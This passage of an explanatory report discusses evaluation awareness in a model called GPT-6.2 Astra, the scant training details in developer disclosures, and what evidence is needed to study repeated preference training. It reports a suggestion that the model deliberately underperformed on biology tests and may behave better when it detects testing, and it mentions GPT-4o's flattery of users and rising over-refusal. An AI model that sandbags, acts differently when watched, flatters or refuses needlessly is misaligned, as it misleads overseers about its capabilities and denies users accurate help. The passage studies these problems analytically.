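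GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores may hide a decline. thezvi also suggests that the model may have deliberately underperformed on biology tests, where OpenAI's own results showed little progress but one outside group found large improvements. The groups may have tested different skills, so the disagreement is weak evidence of deliberate underperformance. Still, evaluation awareness could lower a model's scores for dangerous capabilities as well as raise its scores for good behaviour.

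### What developers disclose about training

OpenAI has said little about how these cases relate to the number of training rounds. By May 2025 it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training, the stage that includes preference training. OpenAI doesn't specify whether each update continued from the previous one. Its general description of the process starts with a pre-trained base model, which, taken literally, would make the updates a form of reset training. User ratings could still carry habits from one update to the next, since people rate the answers of whichever model is in use.

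The data and training section of the GPT-6 Astra system card has three short paragraphs, which mention diverse datasets, filtering to reduce personal information, and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason. It doesn't give the number of rounds or describe who labelled any preferences. The alignment section adds that the model learned from many worked examples of OpenAI's behavioural guidelines, but doesn't explain how OpenAI produced or selected the examples.

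To use such a model as evidence about repeated DPO, researchers would need to know at least the starting model, reference model and labeller for each round. They would also need safety and over-refusal scores from the same tests after every round, because a single score for the finished model can't show whether an earlier version was better.

Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of a single training change. Restoring the old GPT-4o reversed every change in the April update at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing user ratings alone. Astra's alignment training also had several improvements, from the choice of pre-training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. Measuring the effect of one of them would require a second copy of Astra trained without it, which the published comparisons with Sol don't provide.

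These cases are also limited evidence of how common such problems are, because conspicuous problems are more likely to become public. Users could notice the flattery, and the cancelled release of a flagship model was bound to attract attention. A slow loss of accuracy or a gradual rise in over-refusal might not lead to a withdrawal or a public explanation.
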